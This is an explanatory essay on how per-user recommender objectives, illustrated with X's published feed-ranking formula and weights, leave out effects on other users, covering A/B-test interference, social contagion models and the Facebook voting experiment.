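# Effects between users that per-user recommender objectives leave out

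## How a feed is ranked and what an externality is

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a person from far more than they could look through. Social media platforms use recommender systems to fill the feed, the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening the app. In most feeds, the system predicts how the user would respond to each post that could appear and puts the posts with the best predicted responses at the top.

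What one user sees also affects other people. Someone who reads an angry post may reply angrily, forward it to friends, or encourage its author to write another. Whether a ranking system accounts for these effects depends on the quantity it ranks posts by. X, formerly Twitter, has published the code that computes this quantity for its main feed.

### From request to feed

X released the code of its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and updated it on 15 May. X's documentation for the May version (2026) describes a fixed sequence of stages. Suppose a user named Ana opens the app. The system first loads its records of the accounts she follows, the accounts she has blocked or muted, and her recent engagement, which means recorded actions such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

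Next the system gathers candidates, the posts that might go into Ana's feed, from two main sources. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts she follows. Another component, Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. One of its two neural networks turns Ana's history into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. For each post, Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. It then retrieves the posts with the highest totals.

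Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts that Ana has already seen, her own posts and anything from an account she has blocked or muted. The remaining candidates go to Phoenix's ranking model, which X adapted from Grok-1, a language model that the AI company xAI had released. The ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. For each candidate, it predicts the probability of each action on a list of actions Ana could take. The system combines these probabilities into one score using a weighted sum, then sorts the posts by score. After a last check for deleted posts, spam and violent content, the top posts become her feed.

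In the version of the code that X published in August 2026, a few thousand candidates go in, the scoring stage keeps 50, and Ana sees 35, according to JOPR's walk-through, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The other 15 are spares in case the last check removes any.

The ranking model scores each pair of user and post separately. Its prediction for a post depends only on Ana's history and the post itself, not on the other candidates. X's stated reason for this design is that a post's score stays the same whatever else is being scored, so the system can store and reuse it. JOPR found that the August version keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, and a refresh within that time can use the stored scores.

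### The score

The formula at the centre of the ranking stage is short:

score(*u*, *p*) = Σₐ *w*ₐ · P(*a* | *u*, *p*)

Here *u* is the user, *p* is the post, and *a* runs over the actions. P(*a* | *u*, *p*) is the predicted probability that the user takes action *a* on seeing the post, and *w*ₐ is the weight of that action. A likely action moves the post up if its weight is positive and down if its weight is negative.

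The number of actions in the sum depends on the version. X's documentation lists 15, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video and following the author. Four of the 15 have negative weights: marking a post "not interested", muting its author, blocking its author, and reporting. The January code, which Mintlify reproduces, adds up 19 terms. It counts sharing by direct message and by copied link as separate actions, and includes clicks on quoted posts and the predicted viewing time in seconds. Viewing time is multiplied by a weight like the other terms, although it is not a probability. For the May version, nisalrenuja (2026), in *X For You Feed Algorithm*, counts 22 terms, with a fifth negative one for scrolling past a post without stopping. Counts for the later versions disagree. JOPR reports about sixty predictions in August, whereas Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*,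 a thread by a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, counts 31 scores in late 2026. The two may be counting different things, since the code also contains terms with a weight of zero.

An example with made-up weights shows how the sum works. Suppose a like has weight 1, a reply 5 and a report −100, and all other actions are ignored. Two posts are candidates for the top of Ana's feed. The first is a friend's photograph of a new bicycle, which Ana will like with probability 0.20, reply to with probability 0.02 and report with probability 0.0001. The second is a stranger's scornful post about a politician, and its probabilities are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.001 in the same order.

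- Bicycle: 1 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.02 − 100 × 0.0001 = 0.29
- Politician: 1 × 0.05 + 5 × 0.08 − 100 × 0.001 = 0.35

The scornful post comes first, although Ana is four times as likely to like the bicycle. If the weight of a reply were 2 instead of 5, the scores would be 0.23 and 0.11, and the order would reverse. The predictions about Ana are the same in both cases, so the change in order comes from the weight, which the platform's staff choose.

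X's January and May releases named the weights but left out their real values. X added the values on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The table compares the August weights, which Social Media Today gives in rounded form, with those Mick read from the code shortly after 24 November.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
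|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31 | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

In August a repost had a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 5.

According to JOPR, the weights multiply the predicted probabilities for one viewer, and no count of likes or reports appears in the formula. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing 234 by 0.5, is therefore wrong. If the chance that Ana reports a post is 1 in 10,000, the report term takes about 0.023 off its score in her feed. A 10% chance that she likes it adds 0.05. JOPR adds that the weights also allow for how common each action is, because a rare action needs a large weight to move the score at all. The ratio of two weights is therefore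 a poor guide to how much X values one action over another. Reports by other users are not part of this sum, though they might still affect Ana's feed through moderation or through the data on which X trains its model.

Several adjustments follow the sum. When one author has several posts among the candidates, the August code leaves the first at its full score, multiplies the second by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, and never uses a multiplier below 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that Ana does not follow by 0.75. A later step weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-copies do not fill the feed. These rules mostly affect the mix of posts that Ana gets, but one also gives small authors a chance to find readers. It can lift a post to around 15th or 16th place if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than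 1,000 views. This rule is fixed and involves no estimate of what the author or anyone else gains from the exposure.

The sum also doesn't account for why people act. Ana may reply to a post to thank its author or to insult him, and the system records a reply either way. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote that predicting replies had been the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts that provoke anger to get a response. According to his post, which Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reproduces, X knew that angry replies were causing people to see more ragebait. X responded by changing a weight. JOPR found that the reply weight had gone from 5 to 20 for original posts when the author and viewer follow each other. In October, Elon Musk said that X was developing models that better predict viewing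 time and completed reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Better predictions of this kind would make some terms of the sum more accurate but could leave its form unchanged.

Ranking by a weighted sum of predicted actions is older than X's current code. Twitter published such a formula in 2023, and the weights had already changed once by the time the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* discussed them. Facebook (2021) described the same pattern for a user it called Juan, who might be more likely to like a friend's running video than an article, but more likely to share the article. Facebook combined the separate predictions according to which actions people had described in surveys as meaningful and worth their time. Such surveys add a judgement that clicks alone do not reveal, but each person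 is still judging the use of their own time.

### Externalities

An externality is an effect on others that the decision-maker's objective does not count. The objective is the quantity the decision-maker tries to maximize or minimize. For example, a driver who takes her car into town at rush hour weighs her own time and the price of fuel, but not the delay her car causes other drivers, which is a harmful externality.

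Flu vaccination has a beneficial externality. A man who gets vaccinated to avoid a week in bed also becomes less likely to infect his colleagues, who benefit even though he never considered them. People who consider only themselves will tend to drive into town too often and get vaccinated too rarely, judged by the effects on everybody.

The same effect can be an externality of one decision but not of another. If the man gets vaccinated partly for his colleagues' sake, he has taken their benefit into account, and to that extent it is no longer an externality. Identifying a feed's externalities therefore requires knowing both what its objective includes and how the feed affects people. The platform makes the decisions through its ranking system, and on X the working objective for choosing each post is the score and the adjustments made after it.

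### A/B tests and interference

Platforms commonly test changes to their ranking with A/B tests, which are randomised experiments on live users. The platform randomly assigns each user to a treated group, which gets the changed ranking, or a control group, which keeps the old one. After some days or weeks, analysts calculate the difference in means, which is the treated group's average outcome, such as daily minutes in the app, minus the control group's. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the change, so a difference too large to be luck is evidence that the change caused it. Twitter had an experimentation platform of this kind and used it in deciding whether to ship new products, according to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*.

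Experimenters can assign pairs of a post and a viewer to groups instead of assigning whole users. X's August code sorts each pair into one of 100 fixed groups so that X can withhold a chosen percentage of pairs and observe the result. JOPR found this percentage set to zero by default.

An A/B test on users gives the right answer if each user's outcome depends only on that user's own group. Often the outcome also depends on which groups other users are in. Interference occurs when one unit's outcome depends on the treatment given to other units, where a unit is whatever the experimenter assigns to a group. For example, if doctors vaccinate half the pupils in a school, the other half will also catch less flu, because fewer of their classmates can infect them. The difference between the halves is then smaller than the benefit of vaccinating the whole school.

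Something similar can happen on a social platform. Say X tests a new ranking and Ana is in the treated group. The ranking shows her more posts she wants to answer, so she sends more replies. One goes to Ben, who is in the control group and still has the old ranking. He stays in the app for ten more minutes to argue with her. The new ranking caused those ten minutes, but the test counts them in the control group's average.

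X chose the post that started the argument using a score for Ana's feed, which depended partly on the probability that Ana would reply. The argument might make Ben's evening better or worse, but that probability doesn't measure its effect on him.

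## Where effects on other users drop out of the sum

X's total for the day includes Ben's ten extra minutes of arguing, because it adds up every user's time in the app. But those minutes had no influence on the choice of the post that set off the argument. A sum over users can include every effect that one person's feed has on another, as long as each person's term can change when someone else's feed changes. The effects drop out when the platform treats each person's term as if it depended only on that person's own feed.

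### The two totals

Number the users from 1 to *n*. Let *x*ᵢ be the feed that user *i* gets, and let *u*ᵢ be the outcome for that user, which could be minutes in the app, wellbeing or anything else that one might want to add up. The total across all users is then

*W* = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Every feed appears in every term, because Ben's evening may depend on Ana's feed as well as on his own. A platform that ranks each feed by predictions about the person who will read it works with a simpler total:

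*R* = Σᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

*R* is a per-user additive objective, a sum with one term for each user, where each term depends only on that user's own feed. The platform can therefore maximize *R* by choosing each feed separately. It can rank Ana's feed when she opens the app, without considering what anyone else will see. To maximize *W*, it would in principle have to choose all *n* feeds together. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023) therefore treats the joint set of recommendations to all users as the system's action.

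Now suppose that the platform changes user *i*'s feed and leaves all other feeds alone. Write Δ for the resulting change in a quantity. Then

Δ*W* = Δ*u*ᵢ + Σⱼ Δ*u*ⱼ

where *j* runs over all users except *i*. The term Δ*u*ᵢ is the effect on the user whose feed changed. The sum after it contains the cross-user effects, which are the changes in other people's outcomes that come from user *i*'s feed. In *R*, the other users' terms do not contain *x*ᵢ, so they stay the same and

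Δ*R* = Δ*u*ᵢ

Ranking by *R* thus gives cross-user effects zero weight, whether they are good or bad. A more accurate model would improve the platform's estimate of Δ*u*ᵢ, but *R* would still omit the sum over other users.

The missing sum also depends on what the other users' feeds contain. If Ben has already seen a rumour in his own feed, getting it from Ana may change little. A platform therefore can't correct *R* exactly by giving each post one fixed value for its effects on other users.

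### A worked example

Suppose the platform has one slot to fill in user A's feed and can show either post P or post Q. A's predicted engagement is 0.50 for P and 0.45 for Q. A would send P by direct message to two friends, B and C, and receiving it would lower each friend's outcome by 0.10. A would not send Q to anyone. The table gives A's outcome and the changes for B and C, all in the same units.

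| Post | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The ranker compares only the numbers in A's column and picks P, for a total of 0.30. With Q the total would have been 0.45. A would have given up 0.05, and her friends would have avoided a loss of 0.20.

Smaller harms would also make P the wrong choice, since its lead in A's column is only 0.05. A harm of 0.03 each to B and C would reduce its total to 0.44. But if A forwarded P only one time in five, the expected harm to her friends would be 0.04, and P would be the right choice with a total of 0.46.

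Leaving out benefits to other users can lead to the same kind of mistake. If Q were a warning about a fraud, and A would pass it on to friends who needed it, the ranker would still put P first. When a system scores thousands of candidates for one feed, as X's does, neighbouring scores are probably close together, so counting even a modest cross-user effect could change the order.

### When the omission is harmless

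Ranking by *R* loses nothing if there is no coupling, meaning that no user's outcome depends on another user's feed. Boutilier and colleagues describe such a case. Their model calculates how much a user benefits from an item much as X's retrieval stage matches posts to users. If the catalogue is fixed, tastes are stable and the predictions are perfect, the best policy is to give each user the item with the highest predicted benefit, regardless of what other users receive. A service that recommends old films to people who watch them alone comes close to this case.

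Some items make users affect each other because people have to share them. *Crowd Avoidance and Diversity in Socio-Economic Systems and Recommendation* (2013) deals with things that only a limited number of people can use, or that lose value as more people use them. A recommender that sends every visitor in town to the same quiet restaurant will spoil it for all of them, even if it was the best match for each. Any number of people can read the same post, so posts mainly make users affect each other through what readers do next.

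Omitting cross-user effects also leaves the order of posts unchanged if those effects are the same for every candidate. Suppose A would forward Q as well, with the same harm to B and C. The totals become 0.30 for P and 0.25 for Q, so the ranker's choice of P is correct. In general, the ranker chooses the wrong one of two posts only when the other post's advantage in cross-user effects is larger than its disadvantage in the viewer's own outcome.

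Even an effect that is the same for every post can distort decisions other than the order. If every available post harmed other people by 0.60 in total, P would still rank above Q, but the best choice would be to show A neither. Platforms face this kind of choice when they decide how long a feed should be or whether to send a notification.

Items in a social feed seem unlikely to have equal effects on other users. A photograph of a bicycle and a scornful post about a politician differ in how often people share them and in how the recipients react. The size of such differences has to be measured, since it can't be derived from the algebra.

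### Other users' data and other users' outcomes

Recommenders that use collaborative filtering take other users into account in one respect, because they predict a person's tastes partly from the behaviour of people with similar records. If other cyclists who liked the same posts as Ana also liked the bicycle photograph, the system predicts that she is more likely to like it. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz note in *Recommender Ecosystems*, a shorter version of their paper published in 2024, that recommenders often estimate preferences this way.

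A per-user objective can use other users' data without giving weight to their outcomes. Ben's past behaviour can help predict whether Ana will like a post, but the prediction doesn't include what will happen to Ben if she sees it. Let *D* be the records of all users up to now, so that Ana's term becomes *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ; *D*). *D* is already fixed when Ana opens the app, so the platform can change only her own feed in this term, and Δ*R* still contains only the effect on her.

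The harmless case above, in which each user's best match is independent of everyone else's, covers many forms of collaborative filtering, so a system can learn from everyone's data even where users don't affect one another. Over time, however, users do affect one another through the records, because Ana's clicks today become data for Ben's feed tomorrow. A local ranker leaves out that effect as well.

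### Where the assumption enters

The assumption that each outcome depends on only one feed appears in three places: the score computed at request time, the labels used to train the model, and the test used to decide whether to launch a new version.

At request time, every probability in X's score concerns an action by the viewer. Some of those actions reach other people, such as sending a post by direct message. The positive weight on that action accounts for the benefit to recipients only crudely at best, because it is the same for a joke that the viewer's friends enjoy and a rumour that upsets them.

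Twitter's 2023 formula did include another person's action. According to figures that CSMaP reproduces, a viewer's reply to a post was worth 27 retweets, or 75 if the post's author responded to it. The extra credit covered only that one other person, however, and was the same whether the author's response was angry or grateful.

Effects on other users can drop out before scoring, in the training labels. A ranking model learns from past examples, each labeled with what happened. If the model is trained to predict the viewer's actions, the labels record only what the viewer did. When A forwards P, her example shows that she saw and forwarded it. B's reaction goes into a different record, if the platform records it at all. X relies entirely on its model to learn relevance from users' engagement, without hand-made relevance rules, so its ranking depends heavily on what those records contain.

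Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Feed Actor Optimization*, a Microsoft patent application, criticize feed-ranking algorithms for considering only how likely the viewer is to interact with an item. Their score also includes the likelihood that the viewer's interaction will lead to "downstream events" by other users, and the likelihood that a response will prompt the person behind the item to contribute again. They train with labels that record what downstream users did. The parts of the model can have different weights, so the platform could still rank by a weighted combination that includes some of the cross-user effects.

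A patent application is not evidence that Microsoft used the method, but LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, has tried something similar on its live feed. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a LinkedIn ranking system that estimates how sensitive creators are to feedback and redirects feedback so that they post more. In online experiments, the system benefited hundreds of thousands of creators without making the feed worse for readers. A platform can therefore count some effects on other users.

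The launch test relies on the same assumption, as when Ben's extra minutes counted towards the control group. Suppose a corrected ranking gives A post Q instead of P, and B and C are in the control group. A's outcome falls by 0.05, while B and C each gain 0.10. The total rises, but the treated group's result falls and the control group's rises, so a platform that fixed its score and labels but kept its usual test might reject the improvement.

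### Additive values fitted to a shared reward

Research on teams of AI agents uses sums that look like *R* but fits them differently. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to cooperate in simple mazes. Each agent has a value for each possible action, based only on what that agent has observed, and the method adds the two agents' values. No agent has its own reward. Training adjusts the values so that their sum predicts the team's reward, so an agent's value for an action can reflect what the action does for its teammate. In *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) derived what one round of such fitting produces when the data come from agents that explore independently. Each agent's value for an action equals the average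 team value when it takes that action, plus or minus terms that are the same for all its actions. If the terms for A, B and C were fitted this way to their combined outcome, A's term would put Q ahead of P by 0.15, as *W* does. A sum of separate values cannot represent a harm that arises only when two particular feeds both contain P, and the learning may fail to converge. Still, a platform could keep a separate term for each user and account for effects on others if it fitted the terms to a shared outcome.

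### What the missing part contains

The terms in the missing sum depend on what *u* measures and whom the total covers. It is easy to confuse other users' engagement, their welfare, and effects on people who do not use the platform.

The platform already measures other users' engagement, so if B answers A's message or closes the app in annoyance, it can see the change in B's activity. But it attributes that activity to B's own requests and has no record that A's feed caused the change. Even a platform that cares only about engagement or revenue has a reason to trace such effects. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models an ad-funded platform on which the feed that earns the most revenue includes content that is not the best for some viewers, because showing it encourages creators.

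B's own ranker offers some protection against a loss of engagement. If A had reposted P instead of sending it directly, P would have become one more candidate for B's feed. An accurate ranker would show P only if B was likely to engage with it more than with the post it displaced, so the repost would not lower B's engagement with that feed. Any loss would have to come from something else, such as a direct message, a hostile reply, or a bad mood that keeps B away the next day.

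That protection does not extend to welfare, because B's feed also ranks posts by engagement. B might spend half an hour arguing about P and later wish they had never seen it. Suppose P adds 0.10 to the engagement of both B and C while making each of them worse off by 0.10. A ranker that counted everyone's engagement would score P at 0.70 and Q at 0.45, a wider gap than before. Including other users' engagement would then move the feed further from what is good for them.

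*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) simulates a network of users who repeatedly play a game with their neighbours. Each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A user with a cheating neighbour tries to replace that link, and the recommender suggests someone new. Carvalho uses the number of replaced links to represent engagement and the share of cooperators to represent the good of society. Among the simple recommenders compared, the one that always suggested cheaters produced the most replacements. The one that always suggested cooperators produced the fewest, because users with honest neighbours had no need for new ones. Recommenders trained to maximize engagement generally, but not always, led to worse outcomes than those trained to increase cooperation. The simulation is far simpler than a social platform, so it demonstrates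 only that the two goals can conflict.

People who do not use the platform have no term in *R*, and none in *W* as written above, because both sums run over users. *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) gives several examples of how recommendations might affect them. Many people might follow a popular recommended route past a wildlife reserve and disturb it. False claims about vaccines could spread on a social platform and lower vaccination rates, which would weaken a whole population's protection. Amazon's growth can hurt shops that don't sell there. To count such effects, the total would need extra terms, and most of the data for them would have to come from outside the platform.

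Some social goals may not fit into any one user's term in the objective. Boutilier and colleagues mention filter bubbles, in which groups of users see separate bodies of content. Each user might care only about their own feed and be content with it, even though the split makes public debate harder. To count this effect, an objective would need a term for the pattern across all feeds as well as the terms for individual users.

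### Local ranking, myopic ranking and the user's own good

Besides effects on other users, feeds can leave out later effects on the same user. Boutilier and colleagues call a recommendation *local* if the system ignores its impact on other users, and *myopic* if the system maximizes the immediate benefit to the user who receives it. They argue that most research and practice is both. In their example, one creator will leave without a large enough audience, and the plain sum of users' benefits over time is higher if one nearly indifferent user gets her second choice. To find this solution, a system has to account for both other users and later effects, but its objective is still a sum.

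Either fault, myopia or locality, can occur without the other. Suppose a platform ranks Ana's feed by how it predicts each post will affect her chance of still using the app in a year. The ranking accounts for long-term effects, but it is local because it gives no weight to what happens to Ben. A second platform's ranking would be myopic but not local if it counted the distress that a forwarded post causes Ben tonight and ignored whether either of them comes back next month.

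Longer-term metrics for each user can capture part of that user's effect on other people, but only the part that eventually comes back to that user. If Ana's angry replies drive Ben off the platform, and she used to enjoy his posts, her own feed gets worse. A local ranker with a long enough time horizon could count Ana's loss and avoid showing her the posts that provoke her. It would still give no weight to Ben's loss, or to harms to strangers whose absence Ana never notices.

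Engagement can also be a poor measure of what is good for the person who engages, apart from any effect on others. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that many users seem to regret the time they spend on platforms. They attribute this to the assumption that what people do reveals what they want, a problem they think runs deeper than any particular company's incentives. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged posts hostile to an opposing group, which users said made them feel worse.

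Solving this problem would not make the ranker add up effects across users. If a platform replaced A's predicted engagement with a perfect measure of what is good for A, the numbers in her column would change, and Q might even come out ahead, but the ranker would still leave out the columns for B and C. Another platform could add up the engagement of all three users over the coming year, so that its ranking was neither local nor myopic, and still keep them all in the app for longer than they would like.

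## Content, moods and behaviour that pass from user to user

In the example above, A forwarded a post to two friends and the effects stopped there. In practice, B might forward it again, or write an angry post that someone else reads. Contagion is the spread of an effect from one person to the next through what each passes on.

### From one feed to the next

Contagion through a feed takes three steps. The platform shows Ana a post. She shares it, replies to it, or later writes one of her own in the same manner. Ben sees the result and can pass it on in the same way. X's score includes the chance that Ana will share or reply, but not anything that happens afterwards.

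An item can spread from user to user, as when people forward a video unchanged. A behaviour or mood can also spread without anyone forwarding an item. For example, reading a dozen sarcastic posts may lead Ana to write a sarcastic one about her landlord. If Ben then reads her post, the earlier posts have changed what he reads, even though he never saw them.

Items are much easier to trace than behaviour. Each share of a video records a sender and a recipient, so a platform can reconstruct the video's path. Sarcasm leaves no such record. Ana might have written about her landlord that way anyway, and if Ben is sarcastic too, that may be because people choose friends like themselves. The most convincing studies of how behaviour spreads therefore randomly vary what some people see and observe the effects.

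### A model of posting that spreads

Trencséni (2026), in *Network Effects in Randomized Experiments*, models a simple kind of behavioural contagion, in which people post more when they see their friends post more. Time runs in periods, which can be thought of as days. In each period, a user's production, meaning the amount of content the user posts, is

production = baseline + treatment + *ν* × content seen from friends in the previous period

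The baseline is what the user would post without seeing anyone else's content. The treatment is the extra amount that a change to the platform makes the user post directly. The number *ν* (the Greek letter nu) is the peer effect, the extra content a user posts for each extra unit seen. For all users at once, the equation is

*c*ᵗ = *λ* + Δ*λ* *z* + *ν* *A* *c*ᵗ⁻¹

Here *c*ᵗ lists every user's production in period *t*, *λ* is the baseline, Δ*λ* is the direct effect, and *z* is 1 for treated users and 0 for the rest. *A* is the friendship matrix, with a row and a column for every user. An entry is 1 if the row's user sees posts by the column's user and 0 otherwise, so multiplying *A* by *c* gives the total production of each user's friends.

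Suppose the platform treats everyone. In the first period, each user posts Δ*λ* more. In the second, users also respond to their friends' extra posts, which adds *ν* *A* times the first increase. Those responses prompt further responses in the third period, and so on. The total increase is

Δ*λ* × (1 + *ν* *A* + (*ν* *A*)² + (*ν* *A*)³ + …)

applied to a list of ones, one for each user. Each term carries the effect one hop further, from friends to friends of friends and beyond.

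The sum is easiest to calculate if every user has the same number of friends, *k*. When everyone posts one more unit, each user sees *k* more units and posts *νk* more. Each hop therefore adds *νk* times as much as the one before. If *νk* is below 1, the series adds up to Δ*λ* / (1 − *νk*). Otherwise, it has no finite total.

When users have different numbers of friends, the largest eigenvalue of *A*, written *ρ*, replaces *k* in this condition. An eigenvector is a pattern of extra posting across users that keeps its shape as it passes through the network, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the pattern grows. After many hops, the pattern with the largest factor dominates, so the extra posting dies away if *νρ* is below 1. Otherwise, production grows without limit.

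Trencséni's simulations use a baseline of 1 and a direct effect of 0.05. In a network where everyone has 20 friends (*ρ* = 20), if *ν* is 0.025, then *νρ* is 0.5 and the effects across all hops add up to 0.05 + 0.025 + 0.0125 + … = 0.10. If *ν* is 0.045, then *νρ* is 0.9 and they add up to 0.05 + 0.045 + 0.0405 + … = 0.50. These totals are launch effects, the average difference between treating everyone and treating no one. The social multiplier is the launch effect divided by the direct effect.

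| *νρ* | Launch effect | Social multiplier | Periods to reach 95% of the launch effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 100 | 299 |

The network multiplies the baseline as well. When the product is 0.9, untreated users already post 10 units each instead of 1, so an increase of 0.50 is 5% of what they post. When the product is 0.5, they post 2 units each, so an increase of 0.10 is also 5%. The share of the increase that comes through friends is nine tenths when the product is 0.9 and half when it is 0.5. A standard A/B test would measure an increase of about 0.05 in both cases.

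### Hubs and diminishing responses

The average number of friends can be a poor guide to how far posting spreads, because a few users, called hubs, have far more friends than the rest. Suppose a hub with *k* friends posts one extra unit. Each friend responds with *ν* units, and the hub responds to all of them by posting *kν*² more. If *kν*² is above 1, this increase is larger than the hub's first one, and the next is larger still. With *ν* at 0.025, this happens once the hub has more than 1,600 friends, even though the same peer effect was only halfway to the limit on the network where everyone had 20.

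Hubs also raise *ρ* because they appear on many people's lists of friends. A typical user's friends are therefore better connected than the typical user, and content that reaches them goes on to more people. Trencséni compared five types of random network, each with 100,000 users averaging about 20 friends. *ρ* was 1 to 5% above the average number of friends on the three types without hubs, and 2.6 and 3.15 times the average on the two types with hubs.

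With a peer effect of 0.015, the multiplier is about 1.4 on a network without hubs. On the network where *ρ* is 2.6 times the average, Trencséni's approximate formula gives about 2.4, although each user responds to a post in the same way. The gap widens on larger networks of that type because *ρ* grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of users. A peer effect that dies out on a small platform could therefore, in theory, grow without limit on a large one.

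A hub's influence on its friends comes back to it only if it reads what they all post. A celebrity on X doesn't read the posts of a million followers, and a ranked feed limits how much anyone sees. People also have limited time to write. Unlimited growth in the linear model is therefore a sign that the model no longer applies, and Trencséni calls such growth unrealistic.

A second version of the model replaces the content seen, *s*, with *K* log(1 + *s*/*K*), where *K* is a constant, so each additional post has less effect than the one before. An extra post has its full effect on someone who sees almost nothing, half that effect on someone who already sees *K* units, and a tenth on someone who sees 9*K*. Hubs see the most, so this change dampens their responses most. Production then settles at a finite level for any *ν*.

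The multiplier remains, however, because a small treatment still spreads hop by hop, with each user's peer effect reduced according to how much that user already sees. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of reduced effects replaces *νρ* and is always below 1. In Trencséni's simulations with this response, the network effect stayed moderate, but a larger *K* would bring the results closer to those of the linear model.

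Both versions assume that seeing posts never makes people post less. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that negative feedback can dampen an individual effect or even reverse it at the level of society. If each hop multiplied the effect by −0.5, for example because users felt their friends had already said everything, the launch effect would be 0.05 − 0.025 + 0.0125 − …, or about 0.033, and the multiplier would be below 1.

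Some behaviours, such as joining a group chat, usually need encouragement from several friends at once. Trencséni also simulates a case where users adopt a feature once a certain fraction of their friends have it. The feature reaches almost everyone if the platform initially gives it to more than a critical share of users, but stalls below that share. The effect of one more adopter then depends on how many there are already, so no fixed multiplier can describe it.

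### Cascades of a single item

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, model the spread of an item as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events. Some people discover a video through recommendations or search, and some of them share it. Their friends view it after a random delay and may share it in turn. If each view through a share directly causes *q* further views on average, and the discoverers' own shares lead to 100 views, the cascade contains 100 × (1 + *q* + *q*² + …) = 100 / (1 − *q*) views through shares. That is 125 views when *q* is 0.2 and 200 when it is 0.5. When users and videos differ, an eigenvalue below 1 is again sufficient for cascades to die out. The matrix here contains, for each pair of users, the average number of views by one that a view by the other causes.

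Cheng and colleagues used the model to evaluate a redesigned sharing interface on a large social network. The usual comparison between groups estimated a 0.29% increase in views through sharing, which was not statistically significant. Their estimate, which includes later rounds of sharing, was 0.55% and statistically significant. The experiment changed how easily people could share but did not change the ranking.

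### When contagion changes the order of posts

Accounting for cross-user effects changes the order of posts only if those effects differ between posts, so a large multiplier doesn't by itself make a ranking wrong. Posts can differ both in how far they spread and in how they affect the people they reach.

Suppose a ranker must choose between a holiday photograph and a news story for one user's feed. The user's own predicted outcome is 0.50 for the photograph and 0.45 for the story. On average, showing the photograph leads to 0.1 further views and showing the story leads to 1.0, the cascade model's result when each view causes another half a view. The story might be an accurate warning that improves each further viewer's outcome by 0.10, or a false rumour that worsens it by 0.10. For simplicity, assume the photograph has the same effect on each further viewer as the story.

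| Post | User's own outcome | Further views | Total if each further view adds 0.10 | Total if each takes away 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| News story | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

A ranker that scores posts only by the user's own outcome picks the photograph over the story. That is a mistake if the story is a useful warning but correct if it is a rumour. X adds a positive weight on predicted shares, and Facebook has boosted posts it expected people to reshare. Either method would move the story up, whether it is a warning or a rumour.

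### Votes

The largest experiments on contagion through a social network concern voting. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) reports that on 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook placed a banner above the feeds of about 60 million American adults. The banner contained a reminder to vote, a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and pictures of up to six friends who had done so. About 611,000 randomly chosen users got the banner without the pictures, and 613,000 got no banner.

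Bond and colleagues matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher (standard error 0.17) among users who got the banner with pictures than among those who got no banner. The banner without pictures, which was otherwise almost the same, had no measurable effect on turnout.

The experiment measured contagion by comparing friends of users who had received the full banner with friends of users who had received nothing. Since Facebook assigned the banner at random, similarity between friends could not explain a difference. Each close friend who got the banner raised a person's chance of voting by 0.22 percentage points. Close friends were those a user interacted with most on Facebook, about 10 of the average user's 149 friends. The other friends had no detectable effect on turnout.

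Scaled up, these effects come to about 60,000 votes from people who saw the banner themselves and 280,000 from the influence of close friends, for a total 5.7 times the direct effect. Neither estimate is precise. When Bond and colleagues randomly reassigned the banner in simulations, 95% of the estimates per close friend fell between −0.18 and 0.17 points, so the observed 0.22 was only slightly outside the range expected by chance.

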